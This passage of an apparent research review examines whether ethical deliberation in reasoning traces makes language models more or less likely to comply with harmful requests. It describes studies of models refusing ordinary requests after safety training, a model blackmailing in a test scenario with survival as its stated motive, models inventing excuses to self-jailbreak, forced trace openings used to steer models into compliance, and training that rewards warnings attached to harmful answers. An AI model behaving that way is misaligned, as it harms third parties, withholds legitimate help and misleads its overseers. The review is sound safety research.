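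Järviniemi and colleagues interpret this as support for motivated reasoning, in which a model works towards a conclusion it already favours. They listed 15 kinds of clearly invalid argument, all of which favoured the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. This fits their interpretation, but it is weaker evidence than it looks because the maintainer really was a person. Arguments that the maintainer was real were therefore supported by the facts and less likely to be clearly invalid.

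These arguments also make it hard to tell whether the concern in the traces licensed the attack, because a model's conclusion that the victim is imaginary could explain the attack on its own.

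## Does reasoning about ethics change what the model then does?

The text of a reasoning trace can change whether a model refuses, but it is much less clear whether ethical text in particular makes the model more or less likely to comply with harmful requests. Several open-weight models give more harmful answers when they reason than when they don't, while training a model to reason about safety usually makes it refuse more often. Neither finding comes from comparing ethical deliberation with neutral text on the same requests, so neither shows whether ethical deliberation licenses harmful outputs.

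### Holding the trace fixed

*Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* provides the best evidence that the trace matters. Four open-weight models were given 2,446 harmful or borderline requests. For each request, a model wrote five separate traces, then five answers after each trace. A language model scored every answer from 0 (flat refusal) to 1 (full compliance). If the trace made no difference, answers that followed the same trace would vary as much as answers that followed different ones.

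| Model | Average score | Spread across all answers to a request | Spread after the same trace |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 0.621 | 0.212 | 0.108 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 0.645 | 0.230 | 0.118 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.484 | 0.105 | 0.065 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.228 | 0.045 | 0.003 |

The spreads are standard deviations, averaged over requests. Holding the reasoning trace fixed roughly halved them in the two DeepSeek models, which learned to reason by imitating traces from the much larger DeepSeek-R1. It almost eliminated them in GPT-OSS-20B.

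Part of this fall would happen even if traces had no influence. Suppose a model gives five answers after each of five traces, and by chance complies in one of the 25 and refuses in the rest. The standard deviation across all 25 answers is 0.20. Within the trace that preceded the compliant answer it is 0.40, and within the other four it is zero, so the average within traces is 0.08. The averages for Qwen3-8B, where the fall was smallest, are therefore weak evidence that traces influence answers.

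Results for individual requests are more convincing. One request was for lessons in identity theft with stolen credit cards. After two of the five reasoning traces for this request, the Llama-based DeepSeek model complied fully in all ten answers that the researchers sampled, and after the other three it refused every time. Chance would almost never produce that pattern. The fall in GPT-OSS-20B is also far too large for the artefact to explain.

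But a complete trace often contains the decision. One from GPT-OSS-20B ends with "Must refuse", so the refusal that follows is hardly surprising. The experiment also holds the whole trace fixed, including any moral concern, plan for the answer or excuse, so it shows that the trace matters but not which part of it does.

### One sentence at a time

The same researchers also fixed only the opening sentence and had the model continue from each opening 15 times. For the identity theft request, the average score was 0.98 after an opening about "trying to figure out how someone might commit identity theft" and 0.00 after one that began "someone is asking me how to commit identity theft". Both openings mention the same crime, but the first presents it as a problem for the model to solve and the second as another person's request.

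A third opening, which called the request a "really concerning question", came closer to ethical deliberation. It averaged 0.07, about what one harmful answer in 15 would produce. In the other DeepSeek model, the concerned opening averaged 0.15 and the plainer "someone is asking me" opening averaged 0.13. This comparison resembles the one that defines the licensing effect, and it shows no clear difference. The test was also tiny. With 15 answers per opening, the concerned opening would have needed five harmful answers to differ significantly from an opening with none.

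The researchers selected requests whose outcome depended heavily on the reasoning trace. On these requests, the Llama-based DeepSeek model often settled on an outcome within the first few sentences, whereas GPT-OSS-20B settled more gradually. A paragraph of moral reasoning halfway through a trace might therefore come too late to affect the DeepSeek model's outcome but still influence GPT-OSS-20B's.

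### What the model has settled before it reasons

Other evidence suggests that whether a model will refuse is largely predictable before it has written any reasoning. Ri, Panigrahi and Arora (2026), in *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?*, trained a simple classifier to predict refusals from a model's internal state at the first token of the reasoning trace. Given one request that the model went on to refuse and one that it answered, the classifier correctly identified the refused one 84% to 95% of the time, depending on the model. A similar classifier given only the text of the first token did little better than guessing.

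This need not conflict with the experiments on opening sentences, because the two examine different kinds of variation. Models treat most requests the same way every time, so a classifier can do well by telling one request from another. Fixing the trace tests variation within a single request, which is usually small. Ethical text can most affect the outcome for the minority of requests that a model sometimes answers and sometimes refuses.

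Ri and colleagues also cut traces to a fifth of their length and sampled eight answers from each shortened trace. The answers mostly agreed, with an average disagreement below 0.2 on a scale from 0 (complete agreement) to 1 (an even split). A 95-to-5 split would score roughly 0.2.

The researchers then had three language models label each sentence of a trace as leaning towards refusal, compliance or neither. Wherever the lean reversed, the researchers sampled 100 answers from the trace up to the reversal and 100 from the trace just after it. At about 74% of the reversals, at least 95% of the answers already went one way, and the large majority of reversals had little effect on the outcome. A model can evidently write "but stalkers use this kind of access" in the middle of a trace without becoming any less likely to give the instructions.

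A test of the licensing hypothesis should look for turns towards refusal that made compliance more likely. The measure that Ri and colleagues used can detect them, because it is negative whenever the answers move against the new lean. Averaging it over all turns towards refusal would give a rough estimate of whether moral concern backfires. The estimate would still need a comparison with neutral sentences, and it would miss licensing where nearly every answer already complied.

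### Reasoning switched on and off

Qwen3 models can answer with or without a reasoning trace. Mao and colleagues gave three of them the same 2,000 WildJailbreak queries in both modes and counted harmful answers.

| Model | Without reasoning | With reasoning | Difference in points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 35.4% | 41.4% | +6.0 | 3.0 to 9.0 |
| Qwen3-14B | 32.3% | 35.6% | +3.3 | 0.4 to 6.2 |
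| Qwen3-32B | 30.9% | 41.5% | +10.6 | 7.6 to 13.6 |

Reasoning raised harmful compliance in all three models, most in the largest, although the interval for the 14-billion-parameter model only just excludes zero. The intervals were calculated as if the two sets of answers were independent.

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Safer Large Reasoning Models*, report a similar problem in three DeepSeek models, which were much safer with reasoning off. Their remedy, PreSafe, trains the model to decide whether to refuse a request before it starts to reason. They first record which requests a safer model refuses, which can be the same model with reasoning off, and train a small classifier to predict those refusals. They then train the reasoning model so that its internal state after reading a request encodes the classifier's prediction. They also train it to refuse harmful requests immediately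 and to reason as usual about the rest.

Across six models, PreSafe reduced the share of WildJailbreak prompts that a model failed to refuse from 51–64% to 14–25%. In the 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, the rate fell from 64.4% to 18.8%. Ordinary fine-tuning on the same kind of examples, without the training signal on the internal state, reduced it only to 53.6%.

A model can therefore refuse well without deliberating. But these experiments compare reasoning of any kind with no reasoning, so they can't establish that ethical deliberation caused the earlier failures. A trace also contains planning, technical detail and guesses about the user, any of which could make the model more likely to comply. In the harmful traces that Kakkar and colleagues labelled, harmful steps outnumbered safety-preserving ones by about eight to one.

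The comparison does not establish whether the ethical parts of Qwen3-32B's reasoning traces raised or lowered harmful compliance. Suppose that replacing those parts with neutral text would have led to harmful answers 50% of the time. The ethical parts would then have lowered harmful compliance by 8.5 points, even though reasoning as a whole raised it. If the rate with neutral text were 35%, the ethical parts would have raised harmful compliance by 6.5 points.

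Reasoning may also make some models more likely to answer requests of every kind. Ri and colleagues ran each harmful and harmless request 32 times with reasoning on and 32 times with it off. Between 70% and 97% of requests had the same majority outcome in both modes. Where the outcome changed, Qwen3-8B and two other models tended to become more compliant, which helped on harmless requests and hurt on harmful ones. GPT-OSS-20B tended to become less compliant, and no model improved on both kinds of request.

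If a model complies with more harmful requests after reasoning about ethics, a simpler explanation than moral licensing is that it has become more willing to answer requests in general. Moral licensing should raise compliance only when the request is harmful, so a useful control is to test harmless requests that sound dangerous, such as how to kill a Python process (a running program).

### Teaching models to reason about safety

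GPT-OSS-20B may have moved towards refusal because OpenAI trained it with deliberative alignment, which teaches a model to recall safety policies and apply them in its reasoning trace. Qwen3-8B learned to reason mainly by imitating a larger model. The two models differ in too many other ways for the comparison to be conclusive, but it suggests that what a model learns to do with its reasoning matters more than whether it reasons.

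OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) describes how the company first trains a reasoning model to be helpful, without any safety data. OpenAI then gives a model safety-related requests with the relevant policy text, collects the resulting traces and answers, and filters them with a judge model. It removes the policy text from the examples that pass and trains the model on them, so that the model learns to refer to the policy unprompted. Reinforcement learning, which strengthens behaviour that earns a high score, then refines how the model uses its trace.

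In OpenAI's example, a user encodes a request for untraceable payment methods in a simple letter-substitution cipher. The o1 model decodes the message, notes that the user wants to hide from the police, reasons about the policy on illicit behaviour and refuses. According to OpenAI, o1 was better than earlier models both at refusing harmful requests and at answering harmless ones.

This is good evidence that a model can write at length about harm and still refuse, but much weaker evidence that the ethical reasoning caused the improvement. OpenAI compared o1 with GPT-4o and other companies' models, which differed from o1 in many ways, and the training examples included good answers as well as good reasoning.

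*Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* (2026) extends the approach to weaker models by training them on a stronger model's policy-based reasoning traces. It attributes the remaining unsafe behaviour to tendencies in the base model (the weaker model before this training) that the learned reasoning doesn't fully replace.

### Repairing the trace

Mao and colleagues tried two more targeted training methods. One, described earlier, keeps the part of a trace that recognizes the risk and rewrites what follows. The other, Safety Backtrack, keeps the whole flawed trace, including the model's justification for answering, then adds a passage that re-examines the decision and leads to a safe answer.

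On 250 WildJailbreak prompts, Safety Backtrack cut Qwen3-8B's rate of harmful answers from 38.8% to 8.0%. This training showed the model flawed reasoning that made excuses, but only as context. The model learned to write just the self-check and safe answer that followed. When Mao and colleagues trained it to write the excuses too, the rate was 22.4%. Both versions taught the same self-check and safe answers, so practice at writing excuses undid part of the benefit.

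They also reproduced SafePath, which fine-tunes a model to begin every trace with the words "let's think about safety first". It comes closest of all these methods to inserting an ethical opening. Harmful answers fell from 38.8% to 22.8% in Qwen3-8B, from 34.0% to 16.0% in Qwen3-14B and from 35.2% to 22.8% in Qwen3-32B. These results are some evidence against licensing. However, the researchers did not train comparison models to begin with a neutral phrase, such as "let's read the request first", so any fixed opening might have helped.

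Training a model on safe reasoning doesn't always make its answers safer. SafeChain trains a model on about 40,000 examples that pair a request with a safe reasoning trace and a safe answer. Qwen3-8B's average rate of harmful answers across five safety tests was 41.7% before this training and 42.3% after.

Some methods reduce harm mostly by making models refuse more requests of all kinds. Chen and colleagues tested R2D, which trains a model to reason about safety as it works on an answer. With R2D, Qwen3-8B refused 98.5% of harmful requests, up from 73.6%, but it also refused 71.8% of ordinary ones, up from 11.8%. With PreSafe, Qwen3-8B refused 95.5% of harmful requests and 10.8% of ordinary ones.

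Ri and colleagues found a similar problem in a range of safety methods applied either during training or while the model was answering. The methods that reduced harmful compliance mostly pushed models towards refusing harmless requests as well, and did not make the models' reasoning traces meaningfully more deliberative. A model that refuses nearly everything will appear free of licensing, regardless of how its ethical reasoning affects its answers.

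### Training on ethical explanations

Anthropic's *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) most clearly separates ethical reasoning from good behaviour. The researchers wanted to stop Claude Sonnet 4 from giving in to fictional scenarios that tempted it to blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. They trained it on about 10,000 transcripts of similar scenarios, keeping only those in which the assistant resisted. The average rate of misconduct fell from 22% to 15%.

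They then generated new transcripts with extra instructions that improved the responses, and removed the instructions before training. In these transcripts, the assistant again behaved well, but it was more likely to discuss its ethics and values. Training on the best set reduced misconduct to about 3%. The result was similar when every dataset had the same number of transcripts, so the amount of data doesn't explain it.

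If discussing ethics generally licensed misconduct, a model that had learned to discuss ethics more should have behaved worse. But the instructions may have improved the responses in other ways too. The researchers had also switched off the hidden reasoning, so the explanations were part of the reply to the user. And the experiment measures what a model learns from thousands of examples, whereas licensing concerns how writing a particular passage affects what the model does next. Training could improve a model's conduct overall even if individual passages sometimes made it worse.

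Kutasov and colleagues found that training on about 3 million tokens of ethical advice improved the model's behavior as much as training on a far larger set of transcripts in which the assistant itself faced temptation. In the smaller dataset, users described their own ethical dilemmas, and the assistant gave them careful advice based on Claude's constitution, the document that sets out the character and values Anthropic wants Claude to have. The quality of the advice mattered a great deal. When the researchers skipped the step in which Claude revised each response to fit the constitution, the misconduct rate was 19%.

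Unless a model is trained to act consistently with its stated values, those values may have little effect on its behaviour. *Self-CTRL* (2026) reports that language models often fail to follow their own stated principles and that standard training doesn't generally make them do so. A model therefore may not act on a concern it has just expressed. The paper proposes a method that can change either the model's behaviour to fit its stated principles or its explanations to fit its behaviour. For safety-related requests, these explanations are the general rules the model gives for handling them.

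### Moral self-correction

Researchers hoped that moral reasoning would improve a model's conduct even before reasoning models existed. In *The Capacity for Moral Self-Correction in Large Language Models*, Ganguli, Askell and colleagues (2023) asked whether models could avoid stereotypes and discrimination if told to. In one question, a grandson and his grandfather are trying to book a cab, and the model must say who was uncomfortable using the phone. The question doesn't give enough information to tell, so the right answer is that it can't be determined.

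"The Capacity for Moral Self-Correction in Large Language Models" compared three prompts: the question alone, the question with an instruction to avoid bias, and the question with that instruction plus a prompt to think first about how to avoid bias. In the largest model, with 175 billion parameters, the instruction and reasoning together cut the bias score by 84% compared with the question alone. The ability to reduce bias when prompted appeared in models with at least 22 billion parameters.

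In another test, the models decided whether to admit a student to a law course. With no instruction, the largest model favoured white students over otherwise identical Black students by 3 percentage points. With the instruction and moral reasoning, it favoured Black students by 7 points, because the reasoning made the intended correction too strong.

None of these tests involved requests for dangerous help. The comparison with the question alone also doesn't separate the effect of the instruction from that of the reasoning. Ganguli and colleagues cite earlier work in which a general prompt to think step by step increased stereotyping in GPT-3 models. The two findings are only weak evidence that reasoning about how to be fair has a different effect from reasoning in general, because the studies used different models, prompts and tests.

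*How Do Language Models Process Ethical Instructions?* (2026) builds on an experiment in 16 languages that found that ethical instructions did not uniformly improve models' behaviour. Their effect depended on the form of the instruction and on the language. Testing for licensing with only one ethical paragraph, in English, could therefore produce misleading results.

### What an excuse changes inside a model

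*Self-Jailbreaking* gives the most detailed account of how reasoning can lead to harmful compliance. It mainly studies s1.1-7B, a Qwen model that other researchers had further trained on about a thousand reasoning problems, mostly in science and mathematics. After this training, the model was far more willing to answer dangerous requests, even though the training material contained no arguments for answering them.

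The researchers looked for the cause in the model's internal state. They used contrasting instructions to make the original Qwen model either help or refuse, and took the difference between its internal states as a measure of compliance. They measured perceived harm in the same way, using instructions to call a request safe or unsafe. Each measure is a direction in the model's internal state, and the names "compliance" and "perceived harm" are interpretations.

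After reading a harmful request but before starting to reason, s1.1-7B already had a strongly positive compliance score, while the original model's was strongly negative. This suggests that training on mathematics and science had made the model more inclined to comply even before it wrote any justification, which fits the finding that refusals are predictable from the first token.

The model's excuses then made it even more compliant. In 102 cases, the researchers found a sentence in which the model gave itself a reason to answer, such as supposing that the user might be a security professional. They had the model rewrite that sentence until it no longer made an excuse, leaving all the earlier text unchanged. The original sentences raised the compliance score by 3.1 on average and lowered perceived harm by 2.9. The rewritten sentences changed compliance by only −0.2 and perceived harm by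 0.1.

This comparison measured internal scores rather than answers, but a separate experiment tested whether perceived harm affects what the model does. After an excuse, about 90% of the answers outlined how to carry out the harmful request. The more the researchers artificially raised perceived harm at that point, the more often the model refused.

Adding a small amount of safety reasoning to the training data prevented most of the damage. The researchers retrained the original Qwen with as few as 50 examples of reasoning about safety policies mixed into the problems. The resulting model refused over 95% of harmful requests and remained as good at reasoning. About 37% of its safe responses still contained an excuse for answering, but the model was less compliant overall, so these excuses no longer led it to answer.

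The fall in perceived harm fits moral credentials better than moral credits, which would leave the request looking as bad as ever. When the researchers asked whether requests were safe, the reasoning models still called 95% to 99% of them unsafe. This does not necessarily favour credits, even though the models answered the requests anyway, because the question came straight after the request, before any excuse could have changed the judgement.

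The resemblance to credentials is also only partial. In more than 85% of self-jailbreaks, the trace correctly described the request as harmful or illegal. When the researchers replaced the excuse, they kept the earlier text unchanged, so that concern usually appeared in both versions. Only the excuse moved the model towards answering, which makes it the likelier cause of the shift, but the concern could have had its own effect before the excuse appeared.

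The same method could test this by replacing the expression of concern with a neutral sentence and leaving out the excuse. If concern licenses compliance through credentials, the original sentence should raise the compliance score and lower perceived harm more than the neutral one does. If it works through credits, the original sentence should still raise compliance more, but perceived harm should stay the same.

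## Could the ethical sentences be a learned format?

A model might write sentences about harm only because its training examples contained them, and they might have little effect on the answer that follows. The model could then condemn spying and still explain how to spy, without moral licensing being the cause. Many safety sentences seem to be like this, but not all, because a few words about safety at the start of a reasoning trace can make a model refuse much more often.

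### How a model could learn to write the paragraph

Many reasoning models learn to write traces through supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to reproduce example responses. For example, a developer might send a large model thousands of requests, some of them sensitive, and save each trace and answer. The developer then trains a smaller model on the saved responses, adjusting its parameters to make each token in them more likely.

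This makes a sentence about stalking more likely because the example contains one, whether or not that sentence has anything to do with the answer. If the large model nearly always expressed concern when a request mentioned someone else's phone, the small model can learn to do the same. It can separately learn to decide whether to answer based on the request. Those two habits are enough to reproduce the examples, even if the paragraph has no influence on the answer. This account fits the finding that a model's internal state often predicts refusal before the model has written any reasoning.

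Imitating safety reasoning doesn't guarantee safe answers, either. Ri and colleagues tested models fine-tuned on STAR-1, about a thousand examples of reasoning based on safety policies. Qwen3-8B's rate of harmful compliance fell from 86.9% to 41.0%, but GPT-OSS-20B's rose from 26.5% to 71.7%. GPT-OSS-20B had already learned to apply OpenAI's policies, and the new examples may have weakened that training while teaching the model a different style of safety reasoning.

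Training on examples of ethical reasoning could also improve a model's conduct even if the ethical paragraphs it later writes don't affect its actions. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (Hu, Gu and colleagues, 2026) describes research showing that models rarely change their answers when they reflect in a trace, but that training on traces containing reflection makes their first attempts more accurate. The ethical explanations that improved Claude's behaviour in Anthropic's experiments might have worked in the same way.

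### When training joins a warning to an answer

For many requests, such as how to fell a tree, a good reply explains the danger and then the method. A model trained on many such replies could learn to give instructions after a warning. If that habit carried over to a request for help with spying, writing the warning would make the instructions more likely.

If warnings and harmful answers appeared together in training, a model could learn to associate them. The warning would then affect the answer, so it would be more than an empty format. This association would produce a positive licensing effect and look like moral licensing, although its only cause would be the pairing in training.

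Refusals often begin with concern too, so a learned association could also make a model less likely to comply. The phrase "for educational purposes only" probably comes before an answer more often than "this would violate someone's privacy" does. A model might therefore comply more after the first phrase and less after the second, and an experiment that mixed the two could find no average effect.

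Training can produce refusals without any reasoning about the request. *ThinkSafe* (2026) reports that the small model Qwen3-0.6B refused 83.6% of a set of harmless prompts after training with DirectRefusal, a method that adds a fixed reasoning trace to example refusals. But the model may have just learned to refuse, with the fixed trace playing no part.

The closest evidence for an association with compliance comes from Zhang, Loye and colleagues (2025), in *How Should We Enhance the Safety of Large Reasoning Models*. They combined 200 harmful questions with 20 jailbreak templates, collected DeepSeek-R1's responses and kept those that a safety classifier judged safe. In many of the remaining traces, the model rejected the harmful request but hesitated over its framing, such as whether to adopt a persona the prompt demanded. The researchers call this "weak vacillation", and it appeared in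 about a third of the responses before filtering and two-thirds afterwards.

They then trained a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model on different selections of 250 responses. With the filtered responses, jailbreak prompts succeeded 45.0% of the time. Removing examples with other risky patterns but keeping those with weak vacillation did not lower the rate. Removing the examples with weak vacillation as well cut it to 21.0%. Hesitation in the training examples seems to have made the model more compliant, even though the classifier had passed all of those examples as safe.

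However, hesitating over a persona is already a step towards complying, unlike warning about stalking. Removing the hesitant examples may also have removed many of the role-play prompts, changing the requests in the training set as well as the reasoning. The experiment shows that small features of example traces can affect later compliance, but it doesn't show that writing a warning raises compliance.

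### Traces that help without making sense

Models can benefit from traces whose content is irrelevant to the problem. In *Beyond Semantics*, Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025) trained small models from scratch to find paths through mazes on a 30-by-30 grid. Each training example contained a maze, a correct path and a record of how A*, a standard search algorithm, found it. In the "swapped" version, the record came from a different maze, so it had the right form but described the wrong walls, start and goal.

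Both versions used 500,000 mazes. On new mazes of the same kind, the model trained on correct records found a valid path 79.9% of the time, compared with 83.3% for the model trained on swapped records and 10.0% for a model trained on paths alone. On another type of maze, the model trained on swapped records scored 89.1%, and the one trained on correct records scored 56.2%. None of the traces written by the models trained on swapped records was a valid search of the maze being solved.

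In a smaller experiment, swapping only some of the records lowered accuracy, but accuracy recovered as the proportion swapped approached 100%. Valmeekam and colleagues conclude that it matters more for traces to be consistent than correct. *Position* (2025) makes the same argument, but it draws on the same maze research, so it adds little independent support.

Li, Cao and colleagues (2025) ran a similar test with mathematics in *LLMs Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations*. They took 4,618 traces written by another model, damaged them in various ways, and fine-tuned a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on them. The table gives average accuracy on four mathematics tests.

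| Traces used for training | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None (original model) | 54.2% |
| Correct traces | 66.3% |
| Traces that reached wrong answers | 63.1% |
| 70% of digits replaced at random | 62.0% |
| All digits replaced at random | 2.7% |
| "Wait", "but" and similar keywords removed | 63.0% |
| All steps shuffled | 56.1% |
| All steps deleted, leaving the written solution | 49.5% |

The paper reports 56.7% for the original model, but that model's four scores average 54.2%. Wrong answers and missing keywords removed little of the benefit, while shuffling the steps removed most of it. Gaps of two or three points mean little because one of the tests has only 30 problems.

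The maze results are compatible with the ethical sentences being a learned format, since a record from the wrong maze still has its steps in a sensible order. Likewise, an ethical paragraph might matter more for its place in the response than for its argument. One test, which neither study ran, would be to train a model on refusals whose traces discuss the wrong danger, such as food poisoning when the request is about spying.

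Results from mazes and mathematics may not carry over to refusal. Those problems require many steps, and extra text may help regardless of its meaning, by giving the model more computation before it answers. Refusing is a simpler choice, which a model has often made before it starts to reason. The maze models had also never learned English, whereas an ordinary language model has been trained on a lot of text about stalking before it is trained to refuse. Both studies show that models can learn from traces with faulty content, but they don't show that models trained on sensible traces ignore what they write.

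### Are the safety sentences used?

Even sensible traces contain many steps that seem to have no effect on the answer. Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Can Aha Moments Be Fake?*, slightly changed the numbers in individual steps of mathematical reasoning and measured how much the model's confidence in its answer changed. They called a step decorative if the change in confidence was close to zero. About 35% of the steps written by Kimi-K2.6, a model with roughly a trillion parameters, were decorative. Some steps in which a model appeared to check its own work were decorative too. The method can't be applied directly to a sentence about privacy, which usually has no numbers to change.

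The best evidence on safety comes from Ri and colleagues' study of reversals between refusal and compliance. Only 15% to 34% of traces contained a reversal, depending on the model, and 71% to 92% of the reversals had no statistically significant effect on the answer. Of those that did, 87% to 98% moved answers toward the side the trace had switched to.

This supports the format explanation for most reversals and counts against licensing in the rest. But with 100 answers before and after each reversal, even a change in compliance from 50% to 60% would not be significant, so the test could easily miss a licensing effect of six points.

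Zhou, Zare Zade and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Mitigating Deceptive Safety Alignment in Large Reasoning Models*, found that models can still refuse harmful requests when their safety reasoning is lost. They forced models to begin their reasoning traces with text that steered them towards complying. For a sentence to count as safety-aware, the model had to recognise the harm and use it as a reason to refuse, stop or redirect the user. On 313 harmful requests, the share of Gemma4-8B's traces that showed safety awareness fell from 89.1% to 52.1%, but the share of safe answers fell only from 99.4% to 97.4%.

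Gemma4-8B therefore didn't need such sentences to refuse most of these requests. But it refused nearly all of them anyway, so they provide little evidence about requests that the model might either refuse or comply with. On a harder set, safety awareness fell from 63.6% to 29.0% and safe answers from 72.4% to 65.6%. The forced opening could have reduced safe answers directly, rather than by removing the safety reasoning.

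In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) tested individual sentences in the blackmail scenario from Anthropic's research on AI agents. They removed a sentence from a reasoning trace, had the model write the rest again many times, and kept the versions in which the same idea did not return. Removing sentences that planned the blackmail had a larger effect than removing statements of motive, such as "My primary goal is survival". Removing the statements of motive barely changed how often the model blackmailed, so a model's stated reason for acting can evidently have little effect on what it does.

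The researchers also inserted sentences meant to discourage blackmail, including "But is that ethical?" Handwritten sentences had almost no effect on the outcome, although they changed the model's immediate plan in about 65% of cases. Sentences sampled from the model itself, and chosen because they expressed doubt or ethical concern, had much larger effects and sometimes eliminated blackmail. An inserted sentence may have little effect if it doesn't fit the model's own reasoning. But the sampled sentences may also have contained more than concern. One example suggests a delay to reassess the situation, which is already a different plan.

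### Traces do influence refusals

*Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* found that holding a reasoning trace fixed can largely determine whether a model refuses. The ethical sentences could still be decorative, because a trace also contains other sentences. In the example of the partner's phone, the model might write "stalkers use this kind of access" and then "I'll explain the steps and add a note about consent". The second sentence could determine the answer while the first has no effect.

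Other results from Zhang and colleagues fit this view. They trained four models on sets of refusals with different kinds of reasoning. The first set had detailed traces from DeepSeek-R1, which the researchers had prompted to avoid hesitation. The second had a checklist that marked whether the request fell into each of eight categories of harm, such as violence and privacy. The third had an empty trace followed by a standard refusal. The table shows the percentage of harmful answers, averaged over plain requests and two kinds of attack.

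| Model | Before training | Detailed traces | Checklist | Empty trace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 63.3 | 6.7 | 4.0 | 63.3 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 60.0 | 6.0 | 7.3 | 34.7 |
| Qwen3-14B | 60.0 | 6.7 | 2.7 | 1.3 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 52.0 | 3.3 | 2.7 | 26.7 |

The checklist worked about as well as the detailed traces, so the models did not need a long discussion of the harm. *Safety Through Reasoning* (2025) reports a similar result for guard models, which classify requests and responses as harmful or harmless. Training on one-sentence explanations worked about as well as training on explanations that averaged 15 sentences. But even a checklist identifies the harm and leads to a verdict. The poor results with empty traces in three of the four models suggest that some reasoning usually helps.

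A sentence that announces the decision may not cause it either. Macar and colleagues found that when a model screened job applicants, the sentence "Therefore, the answer is no" preceded a rejection 99% of the time but had almost no effect of its own, because the earlier text had already determined the outcome. An ethical sentence could be part of that earlier text.

The most direct evidence that the ethical sentences are not purely decorative comes from adding safety text to models' reasoning traces without retraining the models. Ri and colleagues tested a version of SafePath that places a short safety reminder at the start of the trace. Harmful compliance fell from 70.6% to 30.7% in Olmo-3-7B-Think, from 86.9% to 68.2% in Qwen3-8B and from 26.5% to 22.5% in GPT-OSS-20B. Refusals of harmless requests also rose in all three models, by 28 points in Olmo. The reminder seems to have made the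 models more cautious in general, though the researchers did not compare it with a neutral opening.

Periodic prompts to reflect, by contrast, left Qwen3-8B's harmful compliance at 86.9% and raised GPT-OSS-20B's from 26.5% to 29.8%. GPT-OSS-20B also refused slightly fewer harmless requests, so although the increase is consistent with licensing, the model may just have become more willing to answer.

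### What the format explanation predicts

If the ethical sentences are only a learned format, replacing them with neutral ones should not change how often the model complies with harmful requests. To test this, experimenters need to have the model regenerate everything after the replacement. If they kept a later sentence such as "I'll explain the steps", the answer might stay the same even if the ethical sentences had led to that plan.

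In the invented example from the start, the model complied with 12% of requests after a neutral opening. The format explanation predicts 12% after an ethical opening too. A learned association between warnings and answers could raise the compliance rate to 18%, as licensing would. But an association depends on which words appeared together in training, so a stock disclaimer about a danger unrelated to the request might raise compliance as much as a thoughtful paragraph about the relevant danger.

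## Could models be rewarded for appearing ethical?

Training can also reward ethical language for how it looks to a judge. If a warning raises the score of a harmful answer, the model can learn to write the warning without learning to refuse. Most automated judges in one study rated the same content as safer when it opened with an apology. But other judges give cautious answers lower scores, and it is unclear whether such rewards explain much harmful compliance.

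### How a warning could raise the score of a harmful answer

Reinforcement learning needs a score for every response, and people can't read them all, so developers often use a judge or a reward model. A judge is a language model with scoring instructions, and a reward model learns from examples to predict which of two answers people would prefer. Both work from the text alone. A sentence about consent is easy to detect in the text, but the harm a set of instructions will do is harder to assess because it depends on who reads them.

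In an invented example, a model writes three replies to the request about the partner's phone, and a judge gives each reply up to five points for helpfulness and up to five for responsibility.

| Reply | Helpfulness | Responsibility | Total | Compared with average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | 1 | 5 | 6 | 0 |
| Instructions alone | 5 | 0 | 5 | −1 |
| Instructions with a line about consent | 5 | 2 | 7 | +1 |

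Some common training methods compare each reply's score with the average for the same request and make the replies above it more likely. Here the average is 6, and only the instructions with the line about consent score higher. Without the two points the judge gave for that line, the totals would have been 6, 5 and 5, and only the refusal would have beaten the average. Those two points therefore make training favour helping a stalker over refusing.

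A model trained this way would learn to write the warning and the instructions together, which could produce a positive licensing effect. Copying that pairing from example responses could have the same effect, but a developer could fix that by changing the examples. If the model learned the pairing because it was rewarded, the developer would have to change the judge.

This somewhat resembles moral credentials, except that the judge's view of the harmful answer changes, and the model doesn't need to have any view of itself.

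### Do judges favour moral language?

The clearest evidence comes from a test of whether adding an apology makes a reply seem safer to judge models. In *Safer or Luckier?*, Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant (2025) collected replies to 576 safety-related prompts on subjects such as misinformation and self-harm. They copied each reply and added "I'm sorry, as a chatbot I cannot respond to this" to the start of the copy, leaving the rest unchanged. Eleven judge models had to say which version was safer, and the right answer was always a tie.

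Nine of the 11 models favoured the version with the apology. With GPT-4 Turbo as the judge, that version's wins minus its losses came to 97 points out of a possible 100. Command R Plus nearly always called a tie, and the smaller Command R favoured the version without the apology by 49 points. The altered replies are a crude form of warn-but-answer.

The effect was much smaller when Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant had the judges compare replies from two different models and added the apology to one model's replies. The apology moved five judges by 10 to 15 points in that model's favour and most of the others by less. Swapping the order of the two replies moved one judge by 29 points. In reinforcement learning, a judge typically scores several replies by the same model to the same request. These are more alike than replies from different models but rarely identical, so the effect in training may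 fall between this result and the earlier, larger one. The judges were also models from 2024 or earlier, and newer ones may be less susceptible.

Asking which answer is better overall gives a different result. *AI vs. Human Judgment of Content Moderation* (Pasch, 2025) used 49,938 pairs of answers from Chatbot Arena, where people submit prompts and compare two models' answers. Two judge models compared the same pairs. The table shows how often each type of answer won.

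| Type of response | Users | GPT-4o | Llama 3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary answer | 36% | 46% | 50% |
| Answer with an ethical disclaimer | 38% | 46% | 49% |
| Ethical refusal | 8% | 31% | 27% |

Ethical refusals won nearly four times as often when GPT-4o was the judge as when users were. Part of that gap arises because the model judges declared fewer ties than users did, but it remained after Pasch compared losses as well as wins. Training a model on this preference would mostly teach it to refuse, whereas the reward explanation is meant to account for harmful outputs.

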